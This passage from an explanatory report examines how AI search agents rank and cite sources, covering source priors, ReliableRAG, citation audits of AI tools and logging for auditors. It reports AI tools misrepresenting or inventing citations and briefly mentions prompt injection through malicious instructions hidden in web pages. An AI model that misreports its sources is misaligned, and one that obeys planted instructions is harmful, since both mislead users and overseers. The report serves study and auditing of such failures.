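The test collection had 120 health documents, including ten false ones that closely matched the test questions. Over ten questions, the share of on-topic documents in the top five, whether true or false, rose from 48 to 72 per cent. A source prior contains no information about topic, so the share probably rose because most of the on-topic documents in this small collection came from highly rated types.

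The priors had a much smaller effect on false documents, which filled 16 of the 50 places without the priors and 14 with them. The number of false documents fell for four questions, rose for two and stayed the same for four. This is a weak result, given that the priors cut these documents' scores by 60 or 70 per cent.

It also came from favourable conditions, because every false document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon limit their conclusions to such cases and point out that an adversary could give misleading text a label with a high prior. When they tried such labels, the false documents were harder to suppress. Checking authenticity would help against that trick, but not against a ministry's honest mistake, because the label "government" is correct and the page gets its full 0.90.

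An optional step raises a document's prior according to the priors of the three documents most similar to it. This adds another weakness, because a forger can raise a document's prior by copying official language. For example, if an AI-generated post has a similarity of 0.9 to each of three government pages, its prior rises from 0.30 to 0.54, which is higher than a blog's starting prior. The step made little difference in the test.

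Source types can also be too broad. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site that 61 per cent of the public considers politically independent. All the ones they judged untrustworthy were opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section. A single score for the site would be too high for those pieces or too low for its reporting.

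### A correct blog and a wrong ministry

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug. A health ministry's page gives the wrong figure because of a typing error. A news story and a charity's report repeat it. A pharmacist's blog gives the right figure and links to the drug's approved label, which confirms it. A peer-reviewed paper discusses the drug but not the maximum dose. With invented similarities and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's priors, the scores are:

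| Document | Dose it gives | Similarity | Prior | Score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's page | Wrong | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2nd to 1st |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 5th to 2nd |
| News story | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 3rd to 3rd |
| Charity's report | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 4th to 4th |
| Pharmacist's blog | Right | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1st to 5th |

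If the system passes on three documents, the model receives the wrong dose twice and doesn't receive the correction. It may even treat the news story as confirmation. The blog could not have ranked first by being more relevant, because its score can't exceed 0.50 even at the maximum similarity of 1. Any government page with a similarity above 0.56 will rank above it.

The blog links to the label, so its claim is easy to check, but the ranking doesn't account for this because it uses only the type of source. Weighing each document properly would mean estimating how likely this ministry and this pharmacist are to get this figure wrong.

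Bringing the priors closer together would help the blog, which with a prior of 0.70 would score 0.60 and come second. But when Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried a narrower range of priors on four of their questions, the share of relevant documents rose only from 50 to 55 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the original range. A designer could instead keep the wide range and reserve one place for the most relevant document that contradicts the top result. That document would sometimes be false, so the model would still have to check the disagreement.

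### Making the model use the scores

Ranking determines which documents the model receives, but not how much it relies on each. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with two earlier methods that tried to control that reliance. Credibility-aware generation (2024) trains a model on documents marked with credibility ratings so that it learns to take the ratings into account. CrAM (2025) needs no training and instead reduces the attention the model pays to documents with low scores as it writes. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the text affects the next word.

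Neither method determines what the scores should be. If an official document is wrong but has a high score, a model that follows scores more closely will repeat the error more often. Training a model to discount repeated text addresses a different problem and doesn't identify which source is wrong either.

An older approach from database research, called truth discovery, estimates each source's reliability from agreement between sources. A program starts by rating all sources equally. It scores each claim by the ratings of the sources that make it, re-rates each source by the scores of its claims, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much. A government agency that independent sources often contradict would lose its high rating, which is an advantage over fixed priors. But if other sources copy the agency, including its errors, their agreement raises its rating, so the method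 needs a way to recognise copies.

ReliableRAG, published in August, scores single statements instead of whole documents. It answers questions that need several facts, such as which cartoon character, created in 1934, Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use under a handshake deal. A language model first breaks each document into triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". An evaluator, another language model, gives each triple a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system combines this with the triple's relevance to the question:

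reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The best value of α was 0.4. A model looks at the triples with the highest reliability and chooses the one that does most to answer the question. The system adds this triple to the search query and looks for the next one, repeating until the chain of triples contains enough to answer the question. The final model then receives either the chosen triples or the documents they came from.

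Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, with passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they added a document that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. For example, the false document about the handshake deal said the deal concerned Mickey Mouse. In the "ideal" version of the test, everything from Wikipedia scored 10 and everything from the false documents 1. In the other version, the evaluator estimated the scores. The table gives the percentage of Llama3-8B's answers that exactly matched the correct one on one of the collections, HotPotQA.

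| Method | Ideal scores | Estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model each document's score | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on triples | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on source documents | 55.1 | 32.3 |

When the researchers added the false documents, the accuracy of ordinary RAG without scores fell from 49.9 to 19.3 per cent. Even estimated scores prevented much of this damage. But ReliableRAG lost 13 points with triples and 23 with source documents when it had to estimate the scores, and its best result with estimated scores was less than two points better than simply telling the model each document's score. Removing the low-scoring documents gave 38.6 per cent, almost the same as keeping them with their scores. That favours keeping them, since a low-scoring document may contain the correction to a high-scoring one.

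The estimates were poor partly because single statements are hard to judge. Given one triple from Wikipedia and one from a false document, the evaluator would score the Wikipedia triple higher about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For whole documents, the figure was 86 per cent. Some apparent errors were correct judgements, because false documents also contain true statements. The evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, had also written the false documents. A larger evaluator raised accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent in a simplified version of the system, so better models should narrow the gap.

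The ideal version can't show what happens when a trusted source is wrong, because the correct answers came from the Wikipedia passages that scored 10. Estimated scores could work better in that case, because the evaluator judges each triple against its existing knowledge and may reject a ministry's false statement as readily as a blogger's. The evaluator is prompted to rate each triple's "authenticity", but the examples show that this means truth. A triple falsely stating that Einstein was the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0.

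However, the evaluator may also reject a true statement because it is new. If a health agency lowered a recommended dose last week, a model trained a year ago could give the old dose a 10 and the new one a 2. People use retrieval largely to get information that a model doesn't have, so a system shouldn't discard a document just because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. It would do better to check the document's date and issuer.

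Triples can also lose words such as "an informant stated that", so a system that uses them should store the speaker, document and date with each one.

### Instructing the agent to investigate

A designer can also write the source policy into the agent's instructions, which takes little effort, but the agent may not follow it. Einarsson and colleagues reran their 287 questions with and without the part of the prompt that listed trusted websites. With the list, 21 per cent of citations were to sites on it, compared with 12 per cent without it. The researchers measured only whether the model followed the list, so many of the unlisted sites it cited may have been good sources.

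Small technical changes seem to have mattered more. In the main test, the web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the rerun, the answers cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model, questions and search tool were the same, but the rerun took place a few days later and required citations in a structured format. A designer should therefore check which sources the complete system cites, and again after any change.

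Telling an agent to prefer certain websites amounts to giving them a high score, and it fails in the same way when one of them is wrong. An instruction to investigate can make the agent check the particular statement. For example, before relying on a figure that would decide its answer, an agent could be required to identify who established the figure, look for a later version, and search for corrections or objections without applying source scores. In the drug example, a search for corrections to the ministry's figure might find the pharmacist's blog, and the drug's label would show which figure is correct.

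The check probably works best as a separate step. Pradhan and Goley's models almost always spotted an impossible margin of error when they reviewed a survey on its own, but still gave the survey too much weight in a longer thread. Extra searches take time and may bring in more false documents, so it makes sense to require them only for statements the answer depends on. Source scores can still determine what the agent reads first.

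### Who sets the scores

A table of source scores gives power to whoever writes it. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives its maintainer editorial control, which is awkward for a public institution. Their own list came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project, and they acknowledge that it may carry that project's biases. Iceland's foreign ministry funded the service but had no role in the evaluation. If such a service scored every government page 0.90, a ministry's argument for resuming the talks would get the same score as its notice of the referendum date, even though the government, which had proposed the vote, had a stake only in the argument.

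Fixed scores can also entrench official errors. When a ministry publishes a wrong figure, other institutions copy it, and their high scores make the figure look better supported. Corrections often start with low-scoring sources, such as a patient, a local reporter or a specialist with a blog. The trial judge in *Delgamuukw* similarly gave Aboriginal oral histories little weight because of the type of evidence they were.

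Updating the scores automatically may not fix this. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a rule that adjusted each type's score after every question. Over ten questions, the score for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while those for blogs and users' posts did not change. The rule only updates types that reach the top five results, so a type's low score can keep its sources out of the results that could raise that score. The test also used the correct labels as feedback. A real system would need something like users' reactions, and users who believe an official error would reward the page that contains it.

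But treating all sources equally is also a choice. A system that ranks by similarity alone favours whoever publishes the most text that matches people's questions, and the Pravda network can do that more cheaply than a university can. In Jiang and colleagues' test, adding one false document per question cut ordinary RAG's accuracy by 30 points. Leaving out explicit source scores also doesn't make a system neutral, because language models already favour some sources over others. The Icelandic service ignored the public broadcaster across 287 answers, though nobody had decided that it should.

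This reply seems right. Designers can't avoid favouring some sources, and people can inspect and dispute a written table more easily than a model's hidden preferences. But it supports using scores, not giving everything a government publishes the same fixed score. A better table would give the same issuer different scores for different kinds of statement, depending on its stake in each. It would also keep authenticity separate from reliability, so that a valid signature could not raise a careless report's reliability score. People outside the institution should be able to challenge an entry, particularly when the institution scores its own documents. Einarsson and colleagues also raise the possibility of independent experts labelling sources, or users choosing which websites a search may draw on.

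### What developers tell their models

AI developers also publish general guidance on how their models should behave, part of which concerns web pages and tools. OpenAI calls its guidance the Model Spec. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users, and that a "chain of command" determines which apply when they conflict.

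Text from web pages and tools has little or no authority in that chain. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version ranked untrusted data last, to be ignored by default. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gave the example of a model wrongly following malicious instructions hidden in a website.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance is organised around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. In this version, manipulation by third parties is one of three main sources of risk. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on how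 models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz says models should adapt to such context without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

*Claude's new constitution* lists the parties that Anthropic's model Claude works for as Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users, but not web pages. Anthropic also says it may give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, including tool use.

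A chain of command determines whose instructions an agent should follow, not whose facts it should believe. A user with authority to give instructions may be mistaken about a drug's maximum dose, while a health ministry's website is good evidence of what the ministry recommends even though it has no authority over the agent. Ignoring instructions in retrieved text protects an agent against a page that tells it to send someone's files to a stranger, but not against a typing error on the ministry's page, which contains no instruction to ignore. To guard against such errors, a developer could add a rule that the agent should treat each factual statement in a retrieved document as its author's claim and check how the author knew it before repeating it as fact.

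## Reporting sources to users and auditing agents

Once an agent has confirmed that a ministry's bulletin about a disease is authentic, it can tell the user that "the ministry reported 400 cases." It needs further evidence to say "there were 400 cases," because the ministry may have miscounted or had a reason to give a low figure. An agent that leaves out "the ministry reported" makes a stronger claim without having found any more evidence.

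### When an agent can leave out the attribution

The wording should depend on what the agent has established.

| What the agent has established | What it can write |
|---|---|
| The text names the ministry as its author, but the agent couldn't confirm this | "A document that names the ministry as its author gives 400 cases" |
| The document is authentic | "The ministry reported 400 cases" |
| The document is authentic, but good evidence from elsewhere disagrees | "The ministry reported 400 cases, but hospital records suggest about 600" |
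| The document is authentic, and a separate count agrees | "There were 400 confirmed cases" |

The word "confirmed" matters in the last row, because even a careful ministry counts only the cases that reach a doctor or a laboratory.

An agent can reasonably state a document's content as fact, with a citation but without "according to", in these situations:

- The document itself brings about the fact, as a court order does when it blocks a law, and nobody has revoked it.
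- The issuer recorded a routine matter that it was in a position to know and had no stake in, such as a company's registered address. The agent must also have checked that the record is current and found nothing against it.
- A source with a separate origin confirms the statement, or the agent has checked the fact directly, for example by reading the law that a court order quotes.

In other cases, the agent should keep the attribution and name the original source. For the Curveball reports, "one informant told German officers" is better than "US intelligence reported", which hides that the claim came from a single informant.

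The verb an agent uses to report a statement can also suggest whether the statement is true. "Found", "confirmed" and "revealed" all imply that it is, so an agent that writes "the Burdenko commission found that German troops shot the prisoners" partly endorses a lie. "Claimed" implies doubt. "Said" and "reported" imply neither, so they are the safest choice when the agent has no view of its own.

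An agent that attributes a claim to a source still has to check it. If a ministry reported 400 cases and has since corrected the figure to 600, "the ministry reported 400 cases" is still true, but it gives the reader the wrong number. Too much attribution can also mislead. "According to the space agency, the Moon orbits the Earth" suggests that somebody disputes it, and if every sentence has an "according to", readers can't tell the doubtful statements from the settled ones.

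### How readers respond to citations and labels

Careful wording may not help much if readers treat any citation as proof. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

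Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check the citations. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. That would catch a misquotation but not an error in the source. For example, if a ministry published a wrong figure, someone checking its website would find the same figure.

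The effect also depends on the type of question. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, compared several kinds of explanation for answers based on retrieved documents. Naming the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the source.

A much larger experiment found weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with source labels, one of several indicators of the chatbot's confidence, or no indicator. People trusted answers with source labels or simple confidence labels slightly more than answers with percentages, but ratings often did not differ from those for answers with no indicator. Differences between indicators disappeared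 once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

Before that, participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence indicator gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. They also gave answers marked high confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62, so the indicator affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Participants saw only a screenshot, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they could open links.

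What an agent shows beside a citation can affect whether people notice an error. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, the retrieved passage, and an explanation by a language model. The explanations made checking fast but made people less likely to detect errors. An agent should therefore show the passage it relied on, not just its explanation of why the passage is convincing.

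The best evidence on provenance labels comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts with images. The images were either AI-generated or human-made, and each kind appeared with both true and false claims. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw "AI-Generated" labels, which for some participants were occasionally missing or wrong.

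| Post | Effect of labels on correct judgements |
|---|---|
| AI-generated image, false claim | More correct |
| AI-generated image, true claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, false claim | Fewer correct |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

Labels helped slightly with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI-generated images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, apparently because people took a missing label as a sign of truth. Overall, people who were shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers had to write true captions for some AI-generated images themselves because they found too few real examples.

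A false claim with a real photograph is close to an authentic document with false contents, so this result suggests that authenticity badges could mislead readers. None of these experiments tested a badge confirming that a ministry had issued a document, but readers could easily take one as confirmation that the ministry's figures are correct. Content Credentials carry the same risk because they do not verify that a depicted event took place, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes. A label such as "Issued by the ministry. We have not checked the figures" would be clumsier than a tick but harder to misread.

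### Four questions about a citation

Readers rarely check citations, so auditors need to. An auditor judging an agent's citations should ask four separate questions, because a citation can pass on one and fail on another.

| Question | How an auditor can test it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence:** does the source exist? | Open the address and find the document | Whether the document contains the statement |
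| **Support:** does it say this? | Compare the agent's sentence with the document | Whether the agent used the document, and whether the document is right |
| **Influence:** did it shape the answer? | Remove or alter the document and run the agent again | Whether the document is right |
| **Truth:** is the statement true? | Compare it with evidence that does not derive from the cited source | Whether the agent had good grounds or was lucky |

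When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in early 2025, the obvious problem was citations to pages that did not exist. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly, with rates ranging from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. The researchers did not examine whether the articles were true.

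Those tools are long out of date, but dead links persist. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found in May that between 2.1 and 15.5 per cent of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that would not open. One model cited the official US climate assessment at a government address that had shut down months earlier. The source was real and suitable, but readers could no longer check it.

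Seo and colleagues mainly examined citations that led to a real page. They put 11,200 questions from 28 expert forums to ten models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and used a language model to compare 761,495 citations with the pages' text. In 30.6 per cent of them, the answer misrepresented the page, usually by attributing something to it that it did not contain. They also scored whether the type of source suited the subject, and 27.1 per cent of citations failed, for example because the answer cited a personal blog on a medical question.

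Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8 per cent of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku's rates were 30.1 and 12.3 per cent respectively. An auditor who measured only one of these failures would therefore rank the two models wrongly. Neither measure tests whether the source itself is correct, so a ministry's page with a typing error would pass both if the model quoted it faithfully.

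Two groups tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the overviews' claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April, and Google produced an overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each one with the pages its overview cited. They found that 11.0 per cent of the claims lacked support: the cited pages did not mention 7.0 per cent, contradicted 2.7 per cent and disagreed with each other about 1.4 per cent. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

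The 11 per cent figure may be too high. The researchers did not download social media pages, and if those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Some pages had also changed before the researchers checked them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48 per cent of claims matched their sources, largely because the forecasts had been updated. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so better sources alone would not fix the problem.

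Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a far worse result in September with 3,611 health questions. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the cited statements, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of its cited pages gave that advice. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 per cent of all statements, and an audit of citations alone would miss them.

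The two results are hard to compare. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, while many of the health questions were long and complicated, and the two research groups used different software to judge support. An auditor should therefore test an agent on the kind of question its users ask, because the support rate on other questions may be very different.

A model may answer from its training and then cite a page that happens to agree, so a page can support a statement without having influenced it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss examined how a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether to add a citation. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this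 changed its tendency to cite.

The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. Its internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of its answers. A citation can therefore come from a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. The experiment tested one small model from 2024, mostly on single facts, so it can't show how often today's search agents cite pages they did not use.

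An auditor without access to a model's internal activity can still change a source to test whether it influenced the answer. If the bulletin reports 400 cases, the auditor can give the agent a copy that reports 430. If the agent still answers 400 and cites the altered copy, the figure came from somewhere else. The auditor has to remove other documents with the same figure first, and should try several small changes, since an agent may rightly reject a figure that looks absurd.

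An auditor needs evidence from outside an agent's sources to check whether its claims are true. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and misleading images before and after it published articles on them. In August it listed 39 major errors from five months of testing, many of them failures to recognise forgeries. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission, and the Gemini models still did so after Full Fact published its correction.

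Other errors involved authentic footage with a false description. Four models misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as showing a similar march in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake with a falsely captioned video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. It labeled the authentic video AI-generated, although only the caption was false. A list of mistakes doesn't give an error rate or establish whether the chatbots found bad sources or misread good ones.

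The rates that tests report vary with the claims they use. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. NPR reported in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Because the claims differed, the two results do not establish that chatbots improved between January and August.

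Agnoli and colleagues tested both whether citations supported the overviews and whether the overviews were accurate, so their results come closest to showing how the two are related. They used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Of the 2,065 overviews whose criteria named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 per cent made at least one such claim. How well the citations supported an overview was almost unrelated to its accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others.

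Agnoli and colleagues could not tell whether the pages were wrong or incomplete, or whether the model had written the answer from memory and added citations afterwards. Either way, an auditor can't use citation support as a substitute for checking whether the answer is true, though sources can still be useful.

| Test | What it examined | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025 | Existence, and whether the tool found the right article | Influence and truth |
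| Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | Support | Influence and truth |
| Seo and colleagues, May 2026 | Existence, support and type of source | Influence and truth |
| van Dort and Heuss, June 2026 | Influence, in one small model | Truth, and whether larger systems work the same way |
| Full Fact, August 2026 | Truth | Existence, support and influence |
| Agnoli and colleagues, October 2026 | Support and truth | Influence |

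### An audit with 1,000 documents

None of these tests gives a separate result for sources that are authentic but false. A hypothetical example shows why an audit should. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 1,000 documents and asks whether the main statement in each is true. Of these, 900 are authentic and true, 40 authentic and false, 50 forged and false, and 10 forged and true.

One agent believes every authentic document and rejects every forgery. Another also investigates who knew the facts and looks for contrary evidence, which sometimes leads it to reject a true document. The table shows how many documents each agent judges correctly.

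| Documents | Number | Agent that checks only authenticity | Agent that also investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic and true | 900 | 900 | 870 |
| Authentic and false | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Forged and false | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Forged and true | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **950 (95%)** | **952 (95.2%)** |

The overall scores are almost the same, but the agent that checks only authenticity believes all 40 of the authentic-but-false documents. It detects forgeries perfectly but cannot detect an honest mistake or an official lie. An auditor who reported only "95 per cent accurate" would hide this failure.

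The two agents also make different kinds of errors. The authenticity-only agent believes 40 false statements and rejects 10 true ones, while the investigating agent believes 12 false statements and rejects 36 true ones. If believing a false statement does as much harm as rejecting a true one, the investigating agent is slightly better, with 48 errors to 50. If it does ten times as much harm, the investigating agent is far better, with a weighted total of 156 to 410. The auditor should therefore report each cell and let the people who will use the agent decide how much each kind of error matters.

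Forty documents are too few for a precise result. If the investigating agent catches 30 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be from 60 to 86 per cent. If it scores four out of ten on the forged-but-true documents, its true rate for that kind could plausibly be from 17 to 69 per cent. Testing a few hundred documents of each kind, then weighting the results by each kind's real share, would give a better estimate of the overall score. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the authenticity-only agent would get 50 per cent.

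Authentic-but-false documents are the hardest to collect for an audit. An auditor can't write them, because they would then be forgeries. One good source is documents that their issuers later corrected, such as restated accounts, amended statistics and withdrawn court opinions. The auditor has to hide the correction from the agent and choose cases that the model is unlikely to remember from training. But the agent must have access to some other evidence of the error, or it could pass only by guessing. The auditor should also pair each false document with a true one from the same issuer, so that the agent can't pass by distrusting everything from that issuer.

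The auditor should ask about authenticity and truth separately and accept "can't tell" as an answer to either. A forged charter may describe real rights, but an agent whose only evidence is the charter has no good reason to believe those rights exist. The auditor should count "can't tell" answers separately, because scoring them as errors would reward guessing and scoring them as correct would reward an agent that always gives that answer.

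### What to log

An auditor can apply these questions to an agent's real work only if the agent has kept records. The weather forecasts in Xu and colleagues' test changed within hours, after which nobody could establish whether an overview had misquoted a page or quoted an earlier version correctly. A link is therefore not enough. For each statement that an important part of its answer depends on, an agent's log should contain:

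| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement and wording used | "The ministry reported 400 cases", with attribution |
| Document and version | Weekly bulletin 31, second edition |
| Address and time of access | The bulletin's full web address, 4 December 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Saved copy and hash | The file as the agent received it |
| Passage relied on | Page 3, second table, with its heading |
| Checks of authenticity and status, with results | Listed in the ministry's index, signature valid, no correction found |
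| Reason for trusting the content | The ministry collects laboratory reports, but has a stake in a low figure |
| Other evidence and its origin | One news story, copied from the bulletin, so not counted |
| Decision | Kept the attribution, did not ask a person |

The software that runs the agent should record the addresses, times and files automatically. If the model wrote those entries itself, it could list a page that it never opened. Only the model can give its reason for trusting a document, but the auditor should test that reason, since a model's explanation of an answer may have little to do with how it produced the answer. One way to test the reason is to alter the document and rerun the agent.

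The log should also include searches that found nothing and documents the agent rejected. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the agent looked for a correction or discarded the one blog that had the right figure. Saved copies may contain personal or confidential information, so the operator needs to limit who can read them and how long they are kept.

### When an agent should stop and ask

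When the checks leave a doubt that the agent can't resolve, it can act on the statement, decline to act on it, or ask a person. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, ChatGPT identified 134 articles wrongly but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Neither approach suits every task, because the right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error would do.

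Let q be the probability that the statement is true. If acting on a false statement causes a loss of L, the expected loss from acting is (1 − q) × L. If failing to act on a true statement causes a loss of M, the expected loss from not acting is q × M. Asking the person causes a loss of A, which includes their time and any harm from the delay. If the person can determine whether the statement is true, the agent should ask when A is lower than both expected losses.

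In the example of the engineer's letter about the safety valve, suppose that replacing a sound valve wastes £5,000, leaving a failed valve in place costs £200,000, and an inspection costs £500. The agent should order a replacement without an inspection only if the probability of failure is above 90 per cent, because the expected waste is then below £500. It should leave the valve alone only if the probability is below 0.25 per cent. Between those thresholds, it should ask for an inspection. For a certainly authentic letter from a careful engineer, the probability of failure was 88 per cent, just inside that range.

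The limits depend on the consequences of each choice. If a needless replacement cost £50,000, the agent would need to be 99 per cent sure before ordering one. If the agent were only choosing which of two free leaflets to recommend, asking would usually be more trouble than a mistake. The limits therefore have to come from the people who will bear the consequences, including patients or members of the public who never use the agent.

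The formula depends on the agent's probabilities being roughly right. An auditor can check this in the log. Of all the statements to which the agent gave a 90 per cent chance, about 90 per cent should have turned out to be true. If the real figure is 70, the agent is acting too often without asking. The formula also works badly for very large losses, since an agent can't reliably tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. For those cases the operator should set fixed rules. It makes sense to require a person's approval when:

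- the action is irreversible or could seriously injure someone, and rests on a document's claim;
- the agent could not verify the authenticity of a document that the decision depends on;
- the only source has a stake in the statement;
- an authentic document conflicts with independent evidence, and the agent can't explain the conflict.

These rules would produce roughly the opposite of the pattern found in Google's health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6 per cent of overviews on high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4 per cent on low-risk ones, although the difference was smaller for short questions.

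Asking a person helps only if they can add information. A manager asked "The ministry's bulletin is authentic. Proceed?" will probably approve, and may do so from habit if asked fifty times a day. The agent should instead state what it can't establish, show the relevant passages on both sides, and suggest who might know. For the valve, it should write to the factory, "The letter is authentic, but I have found no inspection record. Can someone look at the valve?", because someone there can check without relying on the letter.
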